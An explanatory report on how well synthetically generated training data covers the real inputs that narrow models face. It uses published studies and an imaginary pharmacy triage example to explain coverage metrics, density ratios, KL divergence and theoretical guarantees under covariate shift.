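# Input coverage in synthetic training data for narrow models

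## Narrow models and the generated data they learn from

A narrow model is a machine-learning model that does one job, such as sorting messages, flagging dangerous conversations, or detecting the phrase that wakes a smart speaker. Its makers judge it only on that job. Narrow models are usually small, so they respond quickly, cost little to run, and fit on a phone or a company's own servers. They learn from examples that pair an input, such as a message, with a label, the right answer for that input. Most tasks need thousands of these examples.

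Collecting thousands of real messages and paying people to label them is slow, and for some tasks it is impossible, so many developers now have a larger model write the examples. The larger model is called the generator, and the narrow model trained on its output is called the student. The examples are synthetic data, a term that also covers the output of simulators. Generators tend to write typical inputs, but real users also send unusual ones. Coverage is the extent to which a synthetic set contains the inputs that occur in real use.

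### An early case: TinyStories

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) trained very small language models on short stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced fluent, nearly grammatical stories several paragraphs long. Models of about 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words.

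The hard part was getting the stories to differ. Eldan said in Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* that when GPT-4 is asked for stories suitable for four-year-olds, about a fifth are about children who go to the park and are scared of the slides. Sampling with more randomness did not fix this. Instead, Eldan and Li drew a random noun, verb and adjective for each story from a list of about 1,500 words, and required the generator to use all three and to include a random feature such as a plot twist.

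That varied the subject matter but left other repeated patterns in place. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. For their replacement dataset, they specified the first letter and part of speech of each story's opening word. The most frequent four-word phrase in that dataset, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories.

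The repetition may have hurt the TinyStories models, but they did not have to handle strange inputs, because Eldan and Li tested them on about fifty story openings prepared by hand. A model behind a company's contact form has to handle whatever people submit.

### From task description to deployment

*Machine Learning Without Data*, by Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, describes the whole process that their company, Distil Labs, sells. The customer supplies a plain-English description of the task and 10 to 50 seed examples, each an input with its correct output. For each new example, the software randomly draws properties such as its difficulty or class, using odds it adjusts to fit the seeds. It then prompts the generator with the description, a few seeds and the drawn properties. The target is about 10,000 examples per task. In the company's trials, 5,000 examples gave worse results than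 10,000, and 15,000 gave similar results.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the generator a random persona and a sample conversation, and tells it to write the first message such a person would send to an AI assistant. *STILTS-NLI* (2026) describes a narrow model that turns plain requests into commands for an astronomy program. Its developers prompted several models for examples in bulk. Whenever the prompt requested more than 20 examples, some newer models wrote a Python script that cycled through the commands' options. Such a script covers the options thoroughly, but it covers much less of the variety in how astronomers might word a request.

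Most of these methods depend on the seeds. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the conventional method, which runs the generator several times on each seed and pools the outputs. The paper assumes seeds with "minimal yet sufficient coverage of the target domain", which is hard to achieve with 50 examples. A set of 50 seeds drawn at random from real messages will miss a kind of message that makes up 3% of real use about one time in five (0.97 to the 50th power is 0.22), and a set of 10 will miss it about three times in four.

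The Distil Labs platform then filters the generated examples. It discards any example that is shorter than the 5th percentile of the seeds' lengths or longer than the 95th, starts with anything but a letter or a digit, or nearly duplicates an earlier example. It also discards any example that shares too little wording with every seed and every example accepted so far. These rules remove bad examples, but they also make the set more like the seeds. For instance, if no seed is a long pasted document, the length rule deletes any long pasted document that the generator writes.

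Training then adjusts an existing small model, here one with 3 or 4 billion parameters, until it reproduces the labels. Learning from a larger model helps most when examples are scarce. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 5 percentage points over ordinary training at 10,000 examples, and the gain shrank as the dataset grew. For specialised tasks, it recommends training on synthetic data first and then on a small human-labelled set.

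In the first of two trials by Golebiowski and colleagues, the student matched or beat a generator more than 20 times its size on nine of ten datasets. The exception was Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, but synthetic data helped there too. A student that had only the seeds scored 76%, and one with the synthetic examples scored 89.5%. The method can work well, but those ten datasets already existed and came with test examples. A firm that turns to generated data because it has nothing else may have only generated data for its final test before deployment, after which its users choose the inputs.

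### Inputs and labels fail separately

In a synthetic dataset, the inputs can be flawed even when the labels are correct, and vice versa. A message about chest pain labeled "not urgent" is a label error. A dataset of ten thousand neat English sentences can have every label correct and still be missing messages in Polish.

Developers often produce inputs and labels in separate steps. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), a project on small models that direct queries to the right software agent, two models wrote the queries and three others labelled them. A majority vote settled 80% of the labels, and the developers gave the rest to the model that had done best on a hundred queries they checked by hand. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which covers Portuguese legal communications, produces the labels first. Code generates a specification (type of act, deadline, sanction and so on), fixed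 rules derive the labels from it, and the system then writes a text to match. Although voting and rules can correct labels, they cannot add a message that no generator wrote.

Wake-word detectors show most clearly that correct labels don't guarantee good input coverage, because their positive labels are almost always right. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, uses a detector called openWakeWord. Its training clips come from a speech synthesiser that speaks the wake word in thousands of variations, and software then adds room acoustics and background noise. Every clip contains the wake word because that is the text the synthesiser reads. However, the detector works only for English wake words, since few synthesisers in other languages offer enough different voices.

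microWakeWord, a smaller relative, also relies on synthetic samples, according to its software page, *pymicro wakeword*. Home Assistant's *Help us make voice better in under a minute* (2024) describes more than 5,800 recordings from volunteers in 30 languages. A model trained on them wrongly rejected 5% of samples, compared with 18% for previous models. The announcement does not describe the test, so other changes may account for some of the drop, but one would expect a drop if the previous models had been trained on too few accents.

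*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes generating pairs of faulty and corrected sentences for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. A generator added mistakes to clean sentences, which served as the labels. The generator then had to correct its own mistakes, and a pair was kept only if the correction matched the original sentence. This check removed about 40% of the data.

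That check makes the labels very reliable, but it is much weaker evidence that the mistakes are the ones people make on phones. The prompt told the generator to act as a schoolteacher listing errors that high-school students would make, and separate rules added typing slips such as swapped letters. Zhang and colleagues worried about this too. Their earlier models had scored differently in offline tests and in live use, and they later reweighted the synthetic sentences to resemble real typing more closely.

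Coverage concerns the inputs, and the inputs are the subject here.

### Why developers generate data anyway

A product that has not launched has no users and therefore no inputs. *CASTLE* (2026), a method for training a lodging search engine before launch, generates the queries instead. Its training mix starts with ten synthetic examples for every real one, and the synthetic share falls as real queries come in.

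Privacy is another reason to train on generated data. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google, which does not want to read what people type, had a large model write phone-style chats and trained Gboard's small models on those first. Next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than when the first stage used web text. Further training on real typing, which stays on users' phones, was "still critical" at launch. Apple uses synthetic emails for a similar purpose. Phones whose owners have opted in compare these emails with recent real ones and report which is closest, with noise deliberately added to the report. Apple can then learn which synthetic emails are often the closest match without collecting any real mail.

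Developers generate data for some events because real examples are too rare. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, generates driving scenes that include a tornado and an elephant in the road. *Fence* (2026) gives the lack of adversarial examples as a main obstacle to training guardrails, the filters that block attacks on chatbots, and adds that human annotation costs too much at the scale required. Cost alone can be reason enough to generate data. TinyStories contains about two million stories, and Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that nobody was going to hire professionals to write those. There is also a safety proposal to give customers a narrow student model instead of access to a strong one.

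Several of these reasons make gaps in the data hard to notice. A team with no users has no real messages to compare its synthetic ones with, and a team that has promised not to read users' messages cannot make the comparison. The practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) most often wanted generated data to be diverse and to resemble real data. Many doubted that it could match real data closely, and one said the two distributions are "not going to be exactly the same".

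### Distribution, support and tail

An input distribution describes how often each possible input occurs. P is the distribution in real use, and Q is the one in the synthetic set. If half of all real messages are clear single questions, their share in P is 50%.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. A kind of input with a small share in Q is still in its support, and the student gets at least a few examples to learn from. Generating ten times as many examples from Q will not produce any of a kind outside its support.

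The tail consists of the many kinds of input that are each rare. In lodging search, *CASTLE* contrasts common queries about popular destinations with tail queries about unusual property types or odd combinations of amenities. Each kind of tail query barely affects the average score, but together they can make up a good part of the input. Privacy methods also reveal the least about the tail. Apple's method for studying requests for custom emoji adds enough noise that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it, which protects users but also hides rare requests.

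### The pharmacy

This example uses an imaginary pharmacy and invented numbers. The pharmacy wants a narrow model that sorts incoming messages into urgent and not urgent, so that a pharmacist sees the urgent ones first. A generator writes the training messages, and the pharmacy trains a student on them. The messages fall into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of real messages (P) | Share of synthetic messages (Q) | Student's error rate |
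|---|---|---|---|
| Clear single question | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Misspelt fragment | 25% | 15% | 6% |
| Two requests in one message | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| Pasted document | 7% | 0% | 40% |
| Another language | 3% | 0% | 50% |

The pattern is plausible. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated and real questions for a document search system and found that the generated ones were detailed, while the real ones were short, often a single phrase. In the pharmacy's data, fragments and double requests are under-represented but present. Pasted documents, such as a hospital discharge letter, and messages in another language are outside the support of Q.

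A good test score would not show that the student is safe to use. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem. PayPal's engineers trained a narrow model to sort requests into 60 kinds of task, using public datasets and generated examples but no real user traffic. The deployed student agreed with the larger model that had labelled its training data on 76.5% of a 200-example test set, but on only 39.0% of 300 requests written by people, even though it had very likely trained on those requests.

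Wu and colleagues mainly blame the difference in phrasing between the hand-written requests and most of the training data. They did not isolate that cause, so their evidence is only suggestive. The hand-written requests also did not come from users, so the router's performance on live traffic is still unknown.

The pharmacy's student can answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", even when the message is a four-page discharge letter. If the pharmacy tests it on more messages from the same generator, the test will contain no letters or messages in another language. The score will therefore not reflect the student's error rates of 40% and 50% on those two kinds of message, and its makers may not know about them.

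## What coverage means and how it is measured

Measuring coverage starts with sorting inputs into kinds. A kind is a group of inputs that whoever is counting treats as alike, such as misspelt fragments. The imaginary pharmacy has only five kinds of message, so its coverage is easy to work out by hand.

### Coverage of the pharmacy's messages

The simplest measure is the share of kinds present. *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (2025), a toolkit for checking synthetic tables, includes this measure as category coverage, which is the number of categories found in both the real and the synthetic data divided by the number found in the real data. The pharmacy's synthetic set lacks pasted documents and messages in another language, so it covers 3 of 5 kinds, or 60%.

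This count gives a kind that makes up 3% of messages the same weight as one that makes up half of them. A second measure weights each kind by how often real users send it:

coverage = sum of P(c) over every kind c that appears in the synthetic set

For the pharmacy this is 50% + 25% + 15% = 90%. The other 10% is the uncovered mass, the share of real inputs of kinds absent from the synthetic set. The uncovered mass usually matters more in deciding whether to deploy the student, because it estimates how many future messages will be of a kind the student never trained on.

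A synthetic set can also contain a kind of input but have too little of it. The density ratio, P(c) / Q(c), measures this for the kinds the set includes. A ratio above 1 means the kind is under-represented. The ratio is 0.625 for clear questions (50/80), 1.67 for fragments (25/15) and 3 for double requests (15/5), so double requests are three times as common in real use as in the training data. For the two missing kinds, the ratio is infinite.

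Measuring coverage requires the density ratio because support alone is too easy to achieve. A program that prints random characters could in principle produce any message a customer might send, so its support includes every kind of message. But the density ratios for real messages would be extremely high, and a student trained on the output would learn nothing useful.

The student's error rates show how much the gaps in coverage affect its accuracy. Multiplying the error rate for each kind of message by that kind's share of all messages, and then by 1,000, gives the number of errors to expect from that kind in 1,000 messages.

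| Kind of message | Errors per 1,000 synthetic test messages | Errors per 1,000 real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clear single question | 16 | 10 |
| Misspelt fragment | 9 | 15 |
| Two requests in one message | 6 | 18 |
| Pasted document | 0 | 28 |
| Another language | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 86 |

The student's error rate is therefore 3.1% on a synthetic test set and 8.6% on real messages. The two missing kinds make up 10% of real messages but cause half of the errors (43 of 86).

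The wrong proportions among the covered kinds matter too. If customers sent only those three kinds, in their real proportions, the student would make 43 errors in 900 messages, or 4.8%. So the skewed proportions raise the error rate from 3.1% to 4.8%, and the missing kinds raise it further to 8.6%. A team that knew the density ratios could correct its test score for the skew by giving double requests more weight. It could not correct for missing pasted documents this way, because its test set has none.

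### Volume, fidelity and diversity

A synthetic set can be large, realistic or varied and still have poor coverage.

A larger training set doesn't improve coverage if the generator writes only one kind of input. A million clear single questions still include only one of the five kinds and cover only 50% of real inputs. Volume does help with kinds that the generator produces rarely. A kind that comes up once in 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 10,000 examples, and almost no chance of being absent from a set of 100,000.

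Fidelity is how well each synthetic example could pass for a real one. If a pharmacist could not tell 10,000 synthetic misspelt fragments from real ones, their fidelity would be perfect, but they would cover only 25% of real messages.

Something like this seems to have happened with image generators. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training images for 200 kinds of object. They trained classifiers on each model's pictures and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the object's name, the newer models' pictures followed the prompt better but produced worse classifiers. The individual pictures were good enough for a classifier trained on real photographs to recognise them fairly well, but many of the weaker models' pictures clustered in a small part of the range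 of real photographs.

Longer prompts raised both coverage and accuracy, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues made them by having a language model describe real photographs, which a team with no real data could not do. They also found that the synthetic pictures had poor fine texture, which longer prompts barely improved, so low coverage explains only part of the decline.

Diversity is how much the synthetic examples differ from one another, regardless of what real inputs look like. A training set split equally among sonnets, chess commentary and weather reports is very diverse, but it has zero coverage for a model that handles messages to a pharmacy, because people don't send pharmacies any of these.

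The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is a pure diversity measure. It needs a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical examples and 0 for two that have nothing in common. For n examples, these similarities fill a table of n rows and n columns. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

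Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of dissimilar examples. A set of ten copies of one sentence scores 1, and a set of ten sentences with nothing in common scores 10.

In the pharmacy example, if messages of the same kind count as identical and messages of different kinds as completely unlike, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of each kind. The synthetic set then scores 1.8 and real messages score 3.6. The sonnets and recipes score highest, at 5.

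| Set of messages | Kinds present | Real inputs covered | Synthetic messages of a real kind | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages, for comparison | 5 of 5 | 100% | – | 3.6 |
| The pharmacy's synthetic set | 3 of 5 | 90% | 100% | 1.8 |
| A million clear questions | 1 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Perfectly realistic fragments | 1 of 5 | 25% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Sonnets, recipes and so on | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |

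Diversity scores are popular partly because they don't require real data. For that reason, *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic tests of AI agents, uses the Vendi score and the entropy of a set of attributes that the user chooses, such as city and type of attraction for a travel assistant. A high score is weak evidence of good coverage, but a low score is a useful warning, since a generator that keeps writing the same message can't be covering much.

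Diversity is also hard to measure well. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) split it into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the examples are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one of these components at a time, and checked whether 21 diversity measures ranked the sets correctly. None of the measures responded to just one component. The most common measure, the average distance between pairs of examples, did worse than several others, including the Vendi score.

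Balance is an odd goal for training data. Real pharmacy messages are far from balanced, so a set in which each kind makes up 20% would score higher on diversity than the real messages do.

### Comparing two distributions

Measures of coverage, unlike measures of diversity, compare the synthetic set with real inputs. Many papers, however, use "diversity" for a score that depends on real data and therefore measures coverage.

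Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard way to measure how far one distribution is from another. It has two directions:

forward KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

backward KL = Σ Q(c) log(Q(c) / P(c))

Forward KL is large when real users often send inputs that the generator seldom writes, so it is the relevant measure for coverage. Backward KL is large when the generator often writes inputs that real users seldom send. In the pharmacy example, backward KL is only 0.24, but forward KL is infinite because Q is zero for two kinds of input that customers send.

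An infinite score is not much use for comparing generators, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) added 1 divided by the number of kinds when they compared real users of AI assistants with language models simulating users. With the same rule, the pharmacy's forward KL is 0.85 for a synthetic set of 10,000 messages and 0.62 for a set of 1,000 with identical proportions. The smaller set scores lower only because the constant is larger relative to its counts and so hides more of the gap.

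Smoothed values therefore need a point of comparison. Mehri and colleagues kept their sets the same size and compared real users with other real users who had similar goals. On coding tasks, this comparison between real users gave a forward KL of 0.025, which is roughly the lowest score a simulator could be expected to reach. All the simulators scored much higher.

Precision and recall are easier to interpret:

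precision = share of synthetic inputs that fall within the support of P

recall = share of real inputs that fall within the support of Q

Precision corresponds to fidelity and recall to coverage. The pharmacy's synthetic set has a precision of 100% and a recall of 90%, which is 1 minus the uncovered mass. Both measures ignore proportions, so recall would still be 90% if the generator wrote one double request in every 100,000 messages.

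These definitions require knowing the two supports, but nobody knows them for free text. In practice, researchers use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a point in space, so that similar texts become nearby points. To estimate recall, they draw a ball around each synthetic point that extends to its k-th nearest synthetic neighbour, then calculate the fraction of real points that fall inside at least one ball.

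This goes wrong when there are outliers. One freakish synthetic message, far from all the others, gets an enormous ball that may take in many real messages quite unlike it. Naeem, Oh and colleagues set out to fix this and several other faults in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Their coverage metric draws the balls around the real points instead. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which concerns simulated people for training robots, gives the formula:

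coverage = (1/N) × the number of real points that have at least one synthetic point within the distance to their k-th nearest real neighbour

Even a perfect generator scores slightly under 100%. If k is 5 and there are as many synthetic messages as real ones, a real message counts as uncovered only when its five nearest neighbours in the combined data are all real. For a perfect generator, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or synthetic, so this happens one time in 32, and the score is about 97%.

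In the pharmacy example, suppose that the kinds of message lie far apart and that real and synthetic messages of the same kind look alike. Real messages outnumber synthetic ones by three to one around a double request, so about 24% of double requests (0.75 to the 5th power) count as uncovered even though the synthetic data contains that kind. The score over all five kinds is 84%, and it rises to 90% if the generator writes ten times as many messages in the same proportions. The score therefore depends on uncovered mass, density ratio and volume, so a fair comparison of two generators requires synthetic sets of equal size.

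Tables are simpler, because their columns often have fixed categories. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, use two measures. The zero-coverage rate is the share of a column's categories that never appear in the synthetic table. The missing-mass rate is the share of real records in those categories, added up over all columns:

missing-mass rate = Σ over columns j, Σ over categories c missing from synthetic column j, of P(Xⱼ = c)

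where Xⱼ is a record's value in column j. They tested two generators on three datasets, covering credit cards, heart disease and census incomes. One generator dropped no categories at all. The other dropped some from four columns of the credit data and one column of the census data, with missing-mass rates of 0.058% and 0.003%. Because the measure adds up columns, a record with two missing categories counts twice, so at most about 17 in every 30,000 credit records were affected.

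Those gaps are tiny, but they are in single columns of tables with a few fixed categories, and the generators had trained on the real table. A language model writing messages from a short description has a much harder task.

### Varying the number of seed problems

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, ran an experiment that separates coverage from volume and fidelity. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems written by people, with about 7,400 for training. They chose some of these as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations on each. The smallest seed set was 0.1% of the training problems, or 7 problems with 999 rewrites each. The largest was 10%, or about 740 problems with 9 rewrites each. All seven synthetic sets were therefore about the same size and came from the same generator.

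Their two scores use the distances between embeddings. Let κ be the average distance between two random examples from a reference set. Let N be the average distance from a synthetic example to its nearest reference example. Let W be the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn the synthetic distribution into the reference distribution. Then:

fidelity = exp(−N / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)

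If every synthetic example resembles something in the reference set, each one has to move only a short distance to reach its nearest reference example. Spreading the synthetic examples out so that every reference example gets its proper share requires moving them farther, and the diversity score reflects this extra distance. Because the score depends on the reference set, it measures coverage in the sense used here.

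If each kind of pharmacy message is a distance of 1 from every other kind, N is 0, because every synthetic message belongs to a real kind. W is 0.30, because 30% of the synthetic messages would have to change kind to match the real shares. κ is 0.66. The pharmacy's set has a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.63 when measured against real messages.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about a billion parameters on each of the seven sets and tested it on GSM8K's test problems. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the diversity score (a correlation of 0.973). Its correlation with fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant with only seven sets. Rewriting the same few problems more times did not make up for starting with so few.

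The reference set was itself synthetic, which limits how far the result generalises. GPT-4.1 wrote the set by rewriting every training problem once. Wang and colleagues chose it so that differences in writing style between people and the generator would not obscure the differences they wanted to measure. The score therefore can't reflect anything that GPT-4.1 never writes, whatever its seeds. The accuracy test doesn't have this weakness, since people wrote its problems. On that test, the model trained on the synthetic reference set did better than one trained on the original problems, so at least for school maths, the generator didn't seem to leave out much that mattered once it had enough seeds.

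The company Distil Labs works from 10 to 50 seeds, about as many as the poorest of the experiment's seven sets had. That comparison is not encouraging, though the company's more varied prompts may do better than plain rewriting.

### How the choice of kinds changes the answer

Coverage depends on how narrow the kinds of input are. If all messages count as one kind, every synthetic set covers 100% of real inputs, but if each distinct message is its own kind, almost no set covers any of them.

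Suppose the pharmacy merges pasted documents and double requests into one kind called "long message". The synthetic set now has 3 of 4 kinds, and the uncovered mass falls from 10% to 3% of real inputs. The student still gets 8.6% of real messages wrong. Kinds are most useful when the student does about equally well on all the inputs within each one, but in the merged kind its error rate is 12% on one part and 40% on the other.

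A synthetic table can include every value in each column and still miss combinations of values. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) measures coverage for both single columns and pairs of columns. If every man in a synthetic table smokes and no woman does, both columns have full coverage, but only two of the four combinations of sex and smoking are present. Yavo and colleagues define a missing case as a missing combination of categories, but their detection procedure checks one column at a time, so it would not find this gap.

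Gaps can also occur in numerical columns. On the heart-disease data, neither of Yavo and colleagues' generators dropped a category, but the synthetic records were much more evenly spaced than the real ones. By one measure, the crowding around each record varied only about a fifth as much as in the real data. The researchers suggest that rare or extreme patients may be under-represented, which a count of categories would not show.

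Some teams list the kinds of input without looking at real inputs. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system called Simula and scores its data by how much of a taxonomy of the subject it covers. By this measure, real datasets almost always covered less than Simula's synthetic ones. The paper attributes this to real data missing large parts of the subject, assuming the taxonomy is complete. That may be right, since a real dataset is only a sample, but a taxonomy can also contain many topics that no user will ask about, and a narrow model gains little from covering those. A taxonomy of pharmacy topics might also lack an entry for some kinds of input, such as pasted documents.

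Embeddings replace this judgement with a calculation, but someone still has to choose the embedding. Su and colleagues found that an embedding built to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic. For a narrow model, the opposite problem may be worse. An embedding that mostly represents topic would place "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" close to a misspelt fragment about the same drugs, so the fragments would look covered when they weren't. Even among embeddings designed to represent meaning, the average-distance measure worked well with one and poorly with another.

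Mehri and colleagues ran into this problem with conversations. When they embedded the raw text, every simulator looked close to real users, since each worked from a goal taken from a real conversation and the topics therefore matched. A gap between simulators and real users appeared only when they had a language model describe how each user behaved, such as how much detail they gave and how they responded to mistakes, and embedded the descriptions instead. With these descriptions, the other choices mattered much less. Using 50 or 2,000 clusters instead of 500 ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, and changing the embedding model altered the order only somewhat.

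These metrics seem able to support rankings but little more. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of fidelity and coverage metrics on simple artificial data where the right answer was known. Every metric failed many of the checks. The nearest-neighbour coverage metric passed only 5 of the 14 checks of whether it measured what it was supposed to, but two of those 5 involved removing nine of ten clusters from the synthetic data, which is the failure that matters most here.

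None of the twelve metrics could detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions matched. The six coverage metrics did not level off as the synthetic set grew past 1,000 points. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another. They accept that their tests are artificial, but argue that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. That seems fair, so a coverage score of 0.9 computed from embeddings should not be read as "90% of real inputs are covered".

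### Why a sample of real inputs is needed

Every formula for coverage includes P, and the only way to learn about P is to look at real inputs. The sample doesn't have to be large. Someone at the pharmacy could read 300 randomly chosen real messages and note whether the synthetic set has anything of each message's kind.

If all 300 messages are covered, the pharmacy could be 95% confident that the uncovered mass is below about 1%. When the uncovered mass is u, the chance of finding no uncovered message among n is (1 − u)ⁿ, which equals 5% when u is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages.

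Large gaps show up in much smaller samples. The pharmacy's real uncovered mass is 10%, so a sample of just 30 messages would include at least one uncovered message about 96% of the time. A sample of 300 would include around 30, which would put the uncovered mass between 7% and 14%. These figures hold only if the sample is random and comes from the same users the student will serve. Messages from one branch in one quiet month may not include the kinds that arrive during a flu outbreak. A classifier trained to tell real inputs from synthetic ones can help find gaps, but it also needs real inputs to learn from.

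A team without real inputs might be tempted by the Good–Turing estimate, a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking. It estimates how much of a distribution a sample has missed, using only the sample:

unseen share = (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / (number of examples)

If a kind of input appears only once in the sample, that example would have been the first of its kind even if it had come last. The share of such examples is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be of a kind not yet seen.

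The estimate applies only to new examples from the same source as the sample. In the pharmacy's 10,000 synthetic messages, the three kinds appear about 8,000, 1,500 and 500 times. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. This is correct for the generator, which produces only those three kinds, but it doesn't apply to customers' messages, 10% of which belong to other kinds.

The estimate is more useful on real messages. If 6 of the 300 real messages are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of future messages will be of kinds missing from the sample. The pharmacy has not yet checked whether its synthetic set covers those kinds.

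## What can be guaranteed when generated data misses real inputs

The pharmacy's student gets 3.1% of synthetic test messages wrong and 8.6% of real ones. The pharmacy can measure only the first number but needs some assurance about the second. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) show when this is possible for a classifier that trains only on generated data and chooses between two labels, such as urgent and not urgent.

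### Different inputs, same labels

The main premise of these guarantees is that an input has the same correct label wherever it comes from. For example, a message is equally urgent whether a customer or the generator writes it, and only its frequency differs between the two sources. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift ("covariate" is their word for an input).

The best possible classifier picks the more likely label for every input. It still makes some errors, because two pharmacists might label the same message differently. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. The guarantees concern excess error, which is the student's error rate minus the Bayes error.

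The premise of correct labels is generous when the generator also writes them. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, studied linear models trained on real and synthetic examples together. They proved that if the real examples lack some feature that matters in use, synthetic labels alone cannot show whether the generator handles that feature correctly. The same data could come from an accurate generator under one true rule or a biased generator under another. A pharmacy with generated discharge letters and no labelled real ones would have this problem. Odunlami and colleagues set this problem aside, so their negative results hold even if every label is right.

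### When the synthetic set can produce everything real

For a student trained on n real examples, the guarantee is:

excess error ≤ constant × √(ε + r(n))

Here ε reflects how far the student's architecture falls short of representing the true rule, and r(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Odunlami and colleagues show that the same guarantee holds for synthetic training, with a larger constant, if the density ratio P/Q has a finite maximum.

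The proof rests on one step. An input's contribution to the real error is its contribution to the synthetic error multiplied by its density ratio. If the ratio never exceeds C, the real error cannot exceed C times the synthetic error. (The paper applies this step to the gap between the student's probabilities and the true ones, then converts the result to error rates, which introduces the square root.)

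In the pharmacy example, the student makes 31 errors per 1,000 synthetic messages. None of the three kinds of message in the synthetic set is more than 3 times as common in real use as in that set, so those kinds can account for at most 93 errors per 1,000 real messages, and they actually account for 43.

A weaker version lets the ratio grow without limit on rare inputs, as long as the average of the ratio raised to some power greater than 1 is finite. The guarantee then improves more slowly as examples are added. If ε is zero, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many examples when the ratio is bounded, and 256 times as many when only the average of its square is finite.

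Odunlami and colleagues tested the favourable case on artificial data. The real inputs were points in a ring, and the synthetic inputs were points in a disk containing the ring. Across 100 runs with each kind of data, small networks improved at similar rates. Results from small synthetic sets varied much more, because a small sample of the disk may put few points in the ring. They therefore recommend generating many more synthetic examples than one would collect real ones.

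Nobody can check in practice that the ratio is bounded. Some image generators build each picture from a short list of random numbers, so their output probably occupies a much thinner region than real pictures do, like a sheet of paper in a room. Other image generators may give every possible picture some probability, and language models do the same for text unless their settings cut off unlikely words. A nonzero probability doesn't help much if a message is too improbable to ever turn up, as with the program that prints random characters.

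*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) also notes that the failures in its counterexamples, which involve missing inputs, would remain even if each missing input had a tiny probability. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that, without strong prior knowledge of the task, a guarantee can require a prohibitive number of examples even when both distributions share a labelling rule.

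### When part of real use is missing

Suppose the generator gives zero probability to some inputs that real users send. Odunlami and colleagues take the best possible classifier and reverse its answer on every missed input. No synthetic example falls among those inputs, so the reversal does not change any score on synthetic data, no matter how much is generated. If the student's architecture is flexible enough to approximate this reversed classifier, some version of the student has nearly the lowest possible error on synthetic data and nearly the highest possible error on the missed inputs.

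Two hypothetical students match the pharmacy's student on the three covered kinds of message, and both make 31 errors per 1,000 on the synthetic test. One gets every pasted document and every message in another language right, so it makes 43 errors per 1,000 real messages. The other gets all of those wrong and makes 143. The pharmacy's student makes 86, about midway between them.

The example also shows a limit on the damage, because missed inputs can add no more than the uncovered mass to the error rate. If the student does equally well on real and synthetic messages of the same kind, then:

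real error ≤ C × synthetic error + uncovered mass

where C is the largest density ratio among the covered kinds. For the pharmacy this gives 9.3% + 10% = 19.3%, more than twice the true rate. The limit is loose, but it makes a random sample of real messages valuable. If the sample showed that the uncovered mass was below 1%, the missed kinds could add at most one percentage point.

The theorem proves only that a bad classifier exists. Many classifiers fit the synthetic data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the architecture, starting parameters and optimisation method.

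### When nothing overlaps

If the synthetic and real distributions share no inputs, the same construction applies to all of real use. When the right answer is always clear, a classifier can have near-zero error on synthetic data and nearly 100% error on real data.

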